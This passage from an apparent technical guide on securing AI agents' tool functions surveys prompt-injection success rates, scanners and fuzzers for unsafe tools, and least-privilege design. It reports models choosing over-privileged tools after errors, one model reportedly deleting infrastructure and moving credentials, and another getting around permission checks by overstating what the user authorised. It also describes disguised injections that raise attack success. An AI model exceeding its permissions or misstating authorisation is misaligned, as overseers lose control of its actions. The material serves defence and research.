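The rates also depend on which attacks the test includes. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September figure for the same model is 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. Anthropic changed other parts of the set-up too, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

The Decoder also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with browser agents. This result does not rule out failures, because if 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about the company's alignment tests, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

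According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, scored 1.000 for resisting injections through connectors (ready-made links to outside services) but only 0.910 on function calling, the kind of interface the shop uses. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in eleven succeeded on function calling. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September, as significantly more robust. On 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's replacement for Fable 5.1. Attack success rates will probably keep falling.

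### What happens over many attempts

A low rate per attempt may not be enough if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

```text
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^1000). That chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt. At 0.1% per attempt, the rate for Fable 5.1, the chance over 1,000 attempts is still about 63%.

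It is plausible that an attacker would make a thousand attempts. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft ran to test defences against prompt injection, a little over 800 participants produced more than 370,000 prompts, an average of roughly 460 each. At the shop, an attacker has to pay for an order to make each attempt through a delivery note, but can post product reviews for free.

But real attempts aren't independent. A model that ignores one hostile note will probably ignore a similar one, and some agents are easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, an average rate of 0.5% could mean that one agent in 200 always obeys and the rest never do. A thousand attempts against a single agent would then have only a 0.5% chance of succeeding even once.

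The measurements fall between these extremes. For Opus 5, the formula predicts 5.8% after 15 attempts, slightly above the measured 4.8%. The gap was much larger for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success within 20 attempts would be 98%, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

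The formula also leaves out learning. An attacker can study each failure and write a better note, which raises the rate over time. The shop can also learn from these attempts and, for example, block a customer whose orders keep arriving with strange delivery notes.

Attackers can also target many agents at once. Anthropic gives the example of sending a thousand inboxes an email with a hidden instruction. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, five will succeed on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they aren't independent, the email might fail everywhere most of the time and occasionally work on nearly all the agents, rather than work on a few each time.

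### Adding warnings to tool descriptions

A developer can try to improve the model's judgement through the tool schema, since the model has little other information about a tool. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, using tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for separate programs, called servers, to offer tools to agents. They first examined 100 MCP servers with 1,856 tools and found security guidance in only 7% of the tool descriptions.

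They tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on servers with known flaws that let a value from the model reach a dangerous operation, such as a shell command or a database query, without a proper check. They wrote 792 malicious prompts covering 130 tools on 45 servers, using ten known jailbreak strategies (ways of getting a model to break its safety rules).

Their method, SpellSmith, leaves the tool's code alone. It adds text to the description about the sensitive operation the tool can perform, the parameters that may carry hostile input, and the calls the model should refuse. In half of the tests, the model also had to review each call against the user's request and the tool's purpose. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

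| Tool description | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this type of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With the best description and the review, attacks succeeded in only one of the 792 cases. But a warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a correct general one, and nearly as well as SpellSmith's. Much of the effect may come from making the model more suspicious rather than better informed. A more suspicious model might also refuse legitimate calls, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

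These attacks came through the user's prompt, so a developer can't tell from the results how well the warnings would work against an attack in a delivery note. The results also come from a single, fairly old model. The warnings don't change the tool's code, so any hostile value that gets past the model does as much damage as before.

SpellSmith could still be useful as a stopgap. Shi and colleagues found that maintainers who fixed a reported flaw took 37 days on average. A developer who relies on someone else's server can add a warning in the meantime.

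### Reaching for a broader tool after an error

A model can also make an unsafe call when nobody is attacking it, for instance because a safer tool has just failed. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* using ToolPrivBench, an existing benchmark of 544 scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools. Any of the tools can complete the task, but three have far more authority than the task needs.

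In one scenario, the agent has to change the manager listed for an employee. It has six tools, three of which make the change through the normal personnel system. Of the other three, one writes directly to the employee database and another uses master credentials to update every company directory. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a maintenance notice, but a second call to the same tool works.

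When every tool worked the first time, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, used a broader tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. When the ordinary tools failed once, in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios the models used a broader tool before they had tried all the ordinary ones.

Parkinson and colleagues then added a label to each tool's description, such as "[Privilege: administer, cost 8/10]", and explained the labels in the system prompt. Separately, they instructed models to use the least privilege necessary and to retry tools at the same privilege level first. Nothing prevented any of the eight models they tested from ignoring the labels or the instruction.

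The first four columns of figures show how often the five larger models used a broader tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The last column shows how often they finished the task without any broader tool, first with no additions and then with both:

| Model | No additions | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished without a broader tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
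| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a broader tool, so they were less effective than they look here. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a broader one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching to the same broader one. It retried the first tool, successfully, only when it had both the labels and the instruction. With the labels, DeepSeek-v3.2 turned to broader tools later but used them in more scenarios (71.3%, against 62.9% without labels).

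The information about privilege seems to matter, because replacing it with each tool's typical response time did not make any model significantly less likely to choose a broader tool too early. But in a smaller test on the two Qwen3 models, most of the labels' effect remained when 30% of them were random. A model may therefore follow a wrong label, so an attacker who could edit the labels could make a dangerous tool look harmless.

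Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a broader tool, but it also finished few tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but if `refund_order` times out, a shop would probably rather the agent stop than look for another way to send the money.

The scenarios were simulated, and the labels separated ordinary tools from broader ones more cleanly than real labels would. But newer models have reportedly behaved in similar ways while doing real work. NeuralTrust says GPT-5.6 Sol takes unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, and that OpenAI attributes this to greater persistence. Anthropic's internal monitoring found cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, got around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating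 what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to complete the user's task.

Training a model to resist injections doesn't necessarily solve this problem, since no hostile text is involved. The persistence that makes a model work around an obstacle also helps it finish long tasks, so laboratories have a reason to keep it. A developer can avoid the problem for a particular function by not registering it.

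### Why the model is not a security boundary

In its post on the Semantic Kernel flaws, Microsoft tells developers that "your LLM is not a security boundary" and advises them to treat every tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input. In its guidance on indirect injection, Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

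The path check in the repaired download function works on the thousandth attempt just as it did on the first, whereas a model with a failure rate of 0.1% may not.

The developer may not control which model makes the decision. In the Gray Swan test, Anthropic's safety classifiers passed about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older Opus 4.8. The switch didn't weaken the defence in this case. Across all scenarios, attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 with Fable 5.1.

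A model can catch misuse that no rule covers. An agent that is allowed to email customers could include one customer's home address in a friendly message to another, but the model might notice it there. It might also notice a line that a stranger has added to a spreadsheet of refunds.

Microsoft also uses probabilistic defences, because deterministic ones aren't available for every case. For example, nobody yet has a deterministic way to detect indirect injections, so Microsoft offers Prompt Shields, a classifier trained to look for them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, combines two probabilistic defences. One inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

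Microsoft's position is therefore compatible with the good results from recent models. Better training makes attacks rarer and harder to carry out, which helps protect every registered function. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single failure would do. An occasional unwanted search through `search_orders` may be acceptable, but one successful attack on `delete_customer` means a lost account, so the shop would need a check in ordinary code or a person's approval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends both for destructive operations, despite the progress it reports.

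## How unsafe tool functions are found, and how common they are

A developer has to notice that a tool is dangerous before deciding how to protect it. Reading the code is enough for the shop's five functions, but an agent may have dozens of tools, many written by strangers. Researchers have therefore built programs that look for unsafe tools. Some analyse the code without running it, while others run the tools on hostile input and record what happens.

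### Following an argument through the code

Taint analysis is a common way to search code without running it. It marks as tainted every value that an outsider could influence, follows these values through the code, and reports any that reach a sink without an adequate check. A sink is an operation that does harm when it receives hostile input, such as a database query or a file write. In a tool, every argument the model controls starts out tainted, because anyone whose text the model reads may have influenced it.

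Suppose the shop registers this function so that staff can try out discounts:

```python
@tool
def discounted_price(order_id: str, formula: str) -> str:
    """Apply a discount formula, such as price * 0.9, to an order."""
    price = db.get_price(order_id)
    expression = formula.replace("price", str(price))
    return str(eval(expression))
```

The analysis goes through it like this:

1. The model supplies both `order_id` and `formula`, so both are tainted.
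2. `order_id` goes into `get_price`. If that function uses a parameterised query, the value can't change the query's command, and the analysis accepts this as an adequate check.
3. The function builds `expression` from `formula`, so `expression` is tainted as well.
4. `eval` runs whatever text it receives as Python code, which makes it a sink. `expression` reaches it unchecked, so the analysis reports the function.

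The function calculates `price * 0.9` correctly, but it would also run other Python code passed in that argument, on the host and with the shop's permissions. The shop could instead accept a percentage, convert it to a number and do the multiplication itself. The function would then no longer need `eval`, which would remove this vulnerability.

The result depends on what the analysis treats as tainted. The price comes from the shop's own database, which seems trustworthy but also holds delivery notes that strangers wrote. Taint analysis also doesn't check whether a value is the right one. The model could pass another customer's `order_id`, and the analysis would accept it because the value does nothing unusual to the query.

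### Why a scanner has to know which functions are tools

The same function could be safe elsewhere in the shop's code. If only a nightly job called it, with formulas a programmer had typed in, no outsider could influence `formula`. A scanner that doesn't check whether a function is registered as a tool has to either report every function like this, which produces many false alarms, or treat the parameters as safe and miss the unsafe tool.

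*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner of the same name that considers whether a function is registered as a tool. It recognises 12 ways of marking a Python function as a tool, including the `@tool` decorator. A finding inside a tool starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function. The scanner shows findings of 0.60 or more as warnings, lists those between 0.30 and 0.60 for information, and hides the rest. Before any other adjustments, the `eval` in `discounted_price` would be shown as a warning if the function were a tool, and listed for information otherwise.

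If Agent Audit detects a check between the argument and the sink, it multiplies the finding's confidence by 0.20. For a finding in a tool, that lowers the confidence to 0.18, so the scanner hides it. Python's `isinstance` counts as such a check, although it tests only a value's type. Checking that `formula` is text could therefore be enough to hide the finding, even though it wouldn't stop an attack.

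Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on a benchmark they built, containing 42 known problems. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms. The scanner's ability to recognise tools explains only part of this gap, because 23 of the 42 problems were in other categories, such as exposed credentials and unsafe configuration files, which the general scanners mostly don't look for.

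Agent Audit follows a value only within one function. If `discounted_price` passed `expression` to a helper function that called `eval`, the scanner wouldn't follow it there. The scanner also works mainly on Python, so it wouldn't have helped with the C# version of `DownloadFileAsync`, even though that function passed `localFilePath` straight to a file write.

### Confirming a flaw by running the code

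A taint report doesn't prove that an attack would work, because the program may never take the reported path in practice, or a check that the analysis didn't account for may block the attack. Researchers can test the report with a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on many generated inputs and monitors the effects.

Traditional fuzzers mostly look for crashes, but a tool that reads a forbidden file may return normally. Fuzzers for tools therefore record each call to a sink, such as `eval` or a function that opens files, and check whether the test input reached it. The input can be harmless, such as code that prints a number, because reaching the sink is enough to show the problem.

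Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with LLMSmith, described in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. It searches the code of agent frameworks for chains of calls that lead from a function developers use to a dangerous one such as `eval`. It found 51 chains in 11 frameworks, and 13.7% of the chains were false alarms. The team then tried to attack finished apps by sending them prompts.

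*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which uses fuzzing to find unsafe tool functions. It finds the sinks in an agent's code and has a language model write a prompt meant to lead the agent to one of them. It then tracks how far the agent gets and revises the prompt. A revision may change the request so that the agent picks the right tool, or change only the data in it so that the argument meets the conditions in the code.

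Liu, Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMSmith on the 20 agents they had tested. Only 10 of its 342 reports were real flaws, far worse than the original 13.7% suggests. The other reports were false because users couldn't control the value at the sink, LLMSmith had wrongly connected two functions, or the developers had added their own checks. The original rate came from frameworks, whose functions are general by design, and it clearly didn't carry over to finished agents.

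LLMSmith also missed 25 of the 35 known flaws in those agents. Sixteen involved sinks that weren't on its three-entry list. The other nine were behind indirect calls, where Python determines which function to call only at runtime. Agents routinely make such calls because the dispatcher looks up each tool by the name in the model's output.

### Flaws that need several tools

Testing tools one at a time misses attacks like the one on Semantic Kernel, in which one tool created a script and another saved it on the host. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such combinations in 20 popular open-source agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web for a patch, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs the file. Although each step fits the task, the agent ends up running code written by a stranger.

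ChainFuzzer starts with tools in which an input can reach a dangerous operation, then works backwards to other tools that could supply that input. The connection may be direct, as when one tool returns a web address and the next opens it, or indirect, as when one tool writes a file that another later reads. This search produces many chains of tools that would never occur in practice, so a language model removes the implausible ones. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found that 183 were correct at every step.

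The fuzzer confirmed 365 flaws, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The agents had only 199 tools in which an input reached a dangerous operation, which means many of the flaws must share a tool, and one repair could remove several of them.

The result also depends on the list of sinks. ChainFuzzer looks for chains that end in system commands, code evaluation, web requests, page templates or database queries. File writes and emails are not on the list, so ChainFuzzer wouldn't have reported the Semantic Kernel attack, which ended in a file write, or an agent that emails the shop's orders to a stranger.

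### Going through the model or straight to the tool

AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and LLMSmith's attacks on apps all depend on a model making the dangerous call. Their results therefore reflect both how unsafe the tool is and how easily a particular model misuses it.

The model can strongly affect whether an attack on an unsafe tool succeeds. For 14 of the 34 flaws that AgentFuzz found, the researchers had to add text to get past restrictions in the prompt or the model's own caution before a harmful input worked. Wu and colleagues measured this effect more directly by testing plain and disguised attacks on the same 100 flaws, which they had already confirmed. With GPT-5.1 as the agent's model, plain attacks reached their goal in 18.2% of trials. When the hostile input was disguised, for instance by splitting it up or encoding it, the rate rose to 88.6%.

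*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The system first runs a taint analysis that treats the tools' parameters as tainted, then works out which registered tool contains each suspicious path so that its prompts can target that tool. Without this matching step, it found flaws in 85 of 130 vulnerable servers rather than 120.

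The models in these tests often blocked an attack by changing the hostile input rather than refusing the request. One tool expected a web address containing a project number. When the prompt put hostile text in that position, the model replaced it with an ordinary number, and the hostile text didn't get through until the fourth round of prompts. With another tool, the model kept escaping the special characters that the attack depended on, and the attack took eight rounds. These changes probably stop some careless attacks, but they are a side effect of how the model produces sensible arguments, and an attacker can revise a prompt just as the testers did.

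Sun and colleagues report that VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 harmless servers and missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones (7.7%). The miss rate is this low partly because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the vulnerable servers. All ten misses were flaws of types it doesn't look for, so they must be among the other 63 servers, whose flaws other people had found. VIPER-MCP missed about 16% of those.

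ToFu, the system from Ananto and colleagues, sends arguments directly to the tool, bypassing the model. They assume that a hostile argument will eventually get past the model. To support this, they showed in six agent frameworks that a model asked only to repeat some text can issue a tool call with the attacker's arguments. ToFu uses a language model only beforehand, to read each tool's description and choose suitable tests. If a tool is described as keeping a path within a workspace, ToFu tries paths outside it and records which files the tool opens.

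On one server, for example, VIPER-MCP's taint analysis found that a tool might fetch any web address it received, including addresses inside the private network. But when VIPER-MCP tried to confirm this, the model called the tool with a normal public address, so VIPER-MCP reported no exploit. ToFu sent hostile addresses directly to the tool and confirmed the flaw.

The table compares the five systems:

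| System | Sample | How the input reached the tool | Confirmed flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 11 frameworks, then 51 apps | Prompts to the apps | 20 in the frameworks; attacks worked on 17 apps | 13.7% of call chains |
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents | Prompts to GPT-4o | 34 | None among 34 reports |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 agents with 998 tools | Prompts to GPT-5.1 | 365 | No overall rate |
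| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 MCP repositories | Prompts to GPT-5.4 | 106 | None on 130 harmless servers |
| ToFu | 273 MCP servers | Arguments sent directly | 253 | 103 of 508 initial reports |

ToFu's false alarms come partly from its broader search. In 182 of its 508 initial reports, it had detected only that a tool accepted an input it should have refused according to its description, not that the tool performed a dangerous operation. The researchers reviewed all the reports by hand and discarded 103 as harmless and 152 as duplicates.

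Direct fuzzing can also do damage. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions that didn't belong to it, and a third started processes without limit. Developers should fuzz tools in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside.

### What counts as a flaw

Some tools exist to run whatever code they receive. Sun and colleagues exclude such tools because users expect them to run commands. Ananto and colleagues take the same view. But when they ran VIPER-MCP on their 273 servers, four of the 11 exploits it confirmed were in tools of this kind. In one, the model had used a tool that runs AppleScript, a scripting language for Macs, to read a system file, and VIPER-MCP counted this as a successful attack. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing.

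Under the researchers' rule, those four exploits are false alarms. But a malicious delivery note that reaches such a tool can do as much harm as one that exploits a bug, and there is no bug to fix. Even when a fuzzer reports no problems, developers still need to consider what the tool does when it works correctly.

### How common unsafe tools are

Studies of this subject measure three different things:

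- how much code contains a sensitive operation
- how often an outsider's input can reach that operation
- how often a test has shown that an attacker can exploit it

The AgentFuzz study allows a rough estimate of all three for the same 20 agents. Their code called sinks in 828 places, and AgentFuzz exploited 34, or about 4%. The researchers then checked 83 of the remaining places by hand. In 78, users had no control over the value. In four, strict checks protected the sink, and one was a real flaw that AgentFuzz had missed. If this sample is typical, user input could reach the sink, or a check in front of it, in about a tenth of the 828 places.

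The same sample suggests that AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws, which would mean it found roughly three-quarters of all the flaws. The paper reports 97%, but that figure counts only flaws the researchers already knew about. The lower estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single missed flaw.

The largest counts are of the first kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the source code of 2,562 MCP applications for calls to sensitive functions:

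| Type of operation | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network, such as opening a connection | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
| File, such as reading or writing | 613 | 24% |
| Memory, such as loading a library | 25 | 1% |

Li and colleagues describe these calls as threats, but their method only detects that the calls are present. A weather server has to contact a weather service, and many servers start other programs with commands that no argument can change. The numbers also depend on which functions a study looks for. Ananto and colleagues found network calls in roughly 60% of repositories, about as often as Li and colleagues did, but they found file access in 50% to 60%, more than twice as often.

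*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes an audit program that also looks for capabilities rather than flaws. The program searches Python code and tool descriptions for telltale words and patterns, and can run a server in a sandbox and record what it does. It detected risky capabilities in 367 (75%) of 491 malicious samples from an existing benchmark. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search flagged only the two written in Python, whereas running the servers flagged all nine.

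These tests contained no harmless servers, so they can't show how often the program raises false alarms. When the program ran the nine servers, it gave five of them the same risk score, although their weaknesses ranged from outdated packages to misleading names. It may have been detecting something the five have in common rather than each one's particular weakness. Despite the paper's title, the program doesn't compare a tool's capabilities with what its task requires, so it can show that a tool is powerful but not that it has more power than it needs.

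The best figure for how many tools let an input reach a dangerous operation comes from ChainFuzzer, which found 199 among 998 tools, or 20%. Wu and colleagues left out tools that contain such an operation but always call it with fixed values. They chose popular agents with many tools, so the share could be quite different among small MCP servers.

An operation can be reachable without being exploitable. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced suspicious paths across 75 open-source repositories, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities. The true number may be higher, because the count depends on whether developers reply.

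Estimates of the third quantity differ enormously. VIPER-MCP's 106 flaws amount to at most 0.3% of the repositories that Sun and colleagues scanned. ToFu found bugs in 118 of 273 servers, or 43%. Much of the difference comes from how the studies counted:

- VIPER-MCP counted a flaw in its large scan only if a model could be led to cause a visible harmful effect. ToFu needed only the tool.
- VIPER-MCP looks for three types of flaw: injected system commands, requests to addresses an attacker chooses, and file paths that lead outside the intended folder. ToFu looks for many more, and 173 of its 253 bugs were of two milder types. In one, a tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display. In the other, an argument can add false lines to a log.
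- Sun and colleagues divide by every repository in their scan. Ananto and colleagues started with 1,404 repositories that offered tools, but kept only the 273 servers in which at least one call succeeded. Many of the others wouldn't start or needed a password.

In a fairer comparison, on the same 273 servers and the same three types of flaw, ToFu found 74 bugs and VIPER-MCP confirmed 11 exploits, including the four in tools meant to run code. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the model, which has to pick the right tool and pass on the hostile argument unchanged. The higher number is more useful to a developer, because a better prompt or a different model could trigger the flaws that VIPER-MCP didn't confirm.

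Even ToFu's share of affected tools is uncertain. The 343 tools with bugs are 10% of the 3,405 in the sample, but only about 1,500 of the sampled tools ran in each repeat test, and the share of those would be about 23%. Most of the 343 have a mild bug rather than one that lets an attacker take over the host.

These figures exclude tools that do harm by working as intended. For example, `delete_customer` would pass every test described here because it takes a valid customer number, sends it to the database in a parameterised query and deletes that customer, which matches its description.

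## Deciding which functions to register

Only someone who knows the agent's task can decide that a support agent shouldn't have `delete_customer`, but functions often become tools before anyone has considered whether the agent should have them.

### Tools nobody chose

This can happen through a misplaced attribute, as it did in Semantic Kernel, or when a developer imports code in bulk, such as a whole class. Some frameworks, including Semantic Kernel, can also read an API description, a file that lists a web service's operations, and turn each operation into a tool. If the shop imports its payment provider's description so that the agent can look up payments, the agent may also get the operations that send money out.

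The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of the most serious software risks. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes two more ways an agent can end up with functions it doesn't need. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a ready-made extension that can also change and delete them. A developer may also try out a plugin, switch to a better one and forget to remove the first.

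The set of tools an MCP server offers can change after the developer connects an agent to it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) states that almost all programs that connect agents to these servers accept new tools at run time. If a remote server adds a `delete_repository` tool in an update, the agent can then call it without anyone having approved it.

A tool can also keep its name and start doing something else. In September 2025, someone changed an unofficial server for the email service Postmark so that its `send_email` tool secretly copied every message to an attacker. The server had 1,500 downloads a week.

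### How much excess there is

When Errico and colleagues wrote about GitHub's official MCP server, it had over 90 tools, whose descriptions took up more than 46,000 tokens. The tools included `delete_file` as well as harmless ones such as `get_pull_requests`. In *Improving GitHub MCP Server Performance and Resource Consumption*, an announcement from the server's maintainers, tonytrg admitted that enabling every tool by default had caused problems for most users.

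The maintainers cut the default to five groups based on which tools people used (GitHub, 2025). GitHub's more recent documentation lists only three, for repositories, issues and pull requests, and anyone who wants every group has to request them. This is a large improvement, but choosing groups by popularity can still leave dangerous tools in the default.

The number of tools is also an unreliable measure of what an agent can do. In October 2025, GitHub merged `create_issue` and `update_issue` into a single tool, `issue_write`, with a parameter for choosing the operation (GitHub, 2025). This shortened the list without changing what the agent could do. The new tools still separate reading from writing. Developers can also enable individual tools by name, so they can offer `issue_read` and leave out `issue_write` (GitHub, 2025).

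*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest measurement of excess, examined 68,312 skills for actions that a user's request didn't authorise or didn't need. Skills are bundles of written instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. One skill, "deep-work", tracks how long someone has worked and draws a chart. If the user asks for last week's chart, the skill's instructions also have the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the machine's network settings and command history.

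The SkillScope program tests whether a request needs an action by running the skill with and without that action. A language model judges whether the run without it still did what the user asked. By these tests, 6,590 skills (9.6%) took actions that at least one plausible request didn't need. In 55% of those skills, the unneeded actions were mainly running commands or code, and in the rest they were collecting or sending data.

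The 9.6% may be too high. On 200 skills the researchers had labelled by hand, the program wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,590 flagged skills would be false alarms. But when the researchers checked 300 of the flagged skills, they estimated that about 94% of the flags were right. The harmless skills in the test were probably harder to judge than most.

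Security practitioners have also become more worried about "excessive agency". It rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). For this edition, OWASP (2026) also checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, says the ranking and the incidents match most clearly on excessive agency.

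### Comparing the tool list at every build

A short automated test can catch most accidental additions. The developer keeps a file of approved tools with the program's code, and the test compares it with the tools that the finished agent really has:

```python
def test_tool_list():
    agent = build_agent("production")
    actual = {tool.name: tool.schema for tool in agent.tools}
    approved = json.loads(Path("approved_tools.json").read_text())
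    assert actual == approved
```

A test can compare the agent's registered tools with a list kept in a file. It runs whenever a programmer changes the code or updates a library, and the build fails if the two lists differ. Somebody then has to remove the new tool or add it to the file. The details vary between frameworks.

Suppose the shop adds Semantic Kernel's plugin for running Python. The developer expects one new tool, but the failed test also lists `DownloadFileAsync`, with a parameter called `localFilePath`. The test can't detect that this function is dangerous. It only prompts a person to check the name before the agent goes live, so it doesn't help if the developer approves the whole list without reading it.

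The test has to get the list from the framework. Searching the shop's own code for attributes would have found nothing, because the attribute on `DownloadFileAsync` was in Microsoft's code. The file should also contain whole schemas, not just names, because a tool like `issue_write` can gain an operation while keeping the same name.

For a remote server, the program needs to repeat the comparison each time it connects and refuse any tool that isn't in the file. Errico and colleagues recommend that the agent then receive a plain "tool unavailable" message and that an administrator review the tool. Refusing unlisted tools follows a principle that *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides on computer security, calls "fail-safe defaults", which means allowing only what has been permitted instead of blocking known dangers. A list of forbidden tools would have let `delete_repository`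 through if nobody had thought to include it.

The comparison might not have caught the Postmark change, because a server's code can change without the schema changing. Errico and colleagues advise organisations to pin the version of each server they use and review every update before installing it. That works for a server the shop runs itself, but if someone else runs it, the shop can't see the code and has to either trust the operator or not use the server.

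### Five questions about a function

The usual guide for deciding which tools to approve is the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that a program should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". That set is easy to work out for the nightly job, which does the same thing every night, but harder for an agent, whose job changes with each question.

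OWASP breaks the problem into three kinds of excess. A tool may have functions the agent doesn't need, its login may have permissions it doesn't need, or it may act without anyone confirming. OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises email but can also send it, so a hostile message could make it forward the user's private mail. The developer could stop this attack by using an extension that only reads mail, connecting it through a read-only login, or having the user press "send" each time.

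Five questions cover most of what a developer needs to know:

1. Does the agent's task need this function?
2. Can the shop reverse the effect?
3. Who sees the effect? The shop can quietly correct an internal note, but it can't take back an email.
4. What else can the function reach, through its login, the network or other programs on the host?
5. What does it make possible together with the agent's other tools?

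A function the task doesn't need should stay developer-only, however harmless it looks. If the task needs only part of a function, the developer can narrow it by writing a smaller function and registering that instead. For example, a function that both reads and changes data can be split into two tools, so that an agent that only answers questions gets only the one that reads. If the task needs a function whose effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, the developer can gate it, letting the agent use it only after some condition is met, such as a person's approval. Any other function the task needs can be registered unchanged.

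The question about combinations is the easiest to forget because it isn't about any single function. Errico and colleagues use a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker may be able to steal private data if an agent can read that data, reads text from strangers, and can send information outside the system.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a 2025 case that had all three. A coding assistant read a malicious file in a public GitHub repository, which led it to leak data from private repositories using a second tool. GitHub has since added a "lockdown mode" for public repositories, which hides content written by people who aren't allowed to change the repository. This mode filters out text from strangers but doesn't remove any of the agent's tools.

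### The shop's five functions

For an agent that answers customers' questions, the decisions could look like this:

| Function | Main concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `search_orders` | Returns other customers' data and text written by strangers | Narrow |
| `refund_order` | Pays out money that is hard to get back | Split, and gate the payment |
| `save_report` | The task doesn't need it | Keep developer-only |
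| `send_email` | Sends any text to anyone | Narrow |
| `delete_customer` | Permanent, and the task doesn't need it | Keep developer-only |

The agent can't do its job without `search_orders`, and searching changes nothing. But the function supplies two parts of the trifecta, because orders contain both private addresses and delivery notes. A narrower version would search only the signed-in customer's orders and leave out the delivery note, which hardly anyone asks about. It should also connect to the database with a login that can only read orders, so that a mistake in the function couldn't change or delete anything.

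The agent doesn't need `refund_order` to answer questions, so the simplest choice is to leave it out. If the shop wants the agent to handle refunds, it can split the function into two tools. The agent could use one, say `check_refund`, to tell the customer whether an order qualifies. It could use the other to pay the refund, but only after an employee had approved it.

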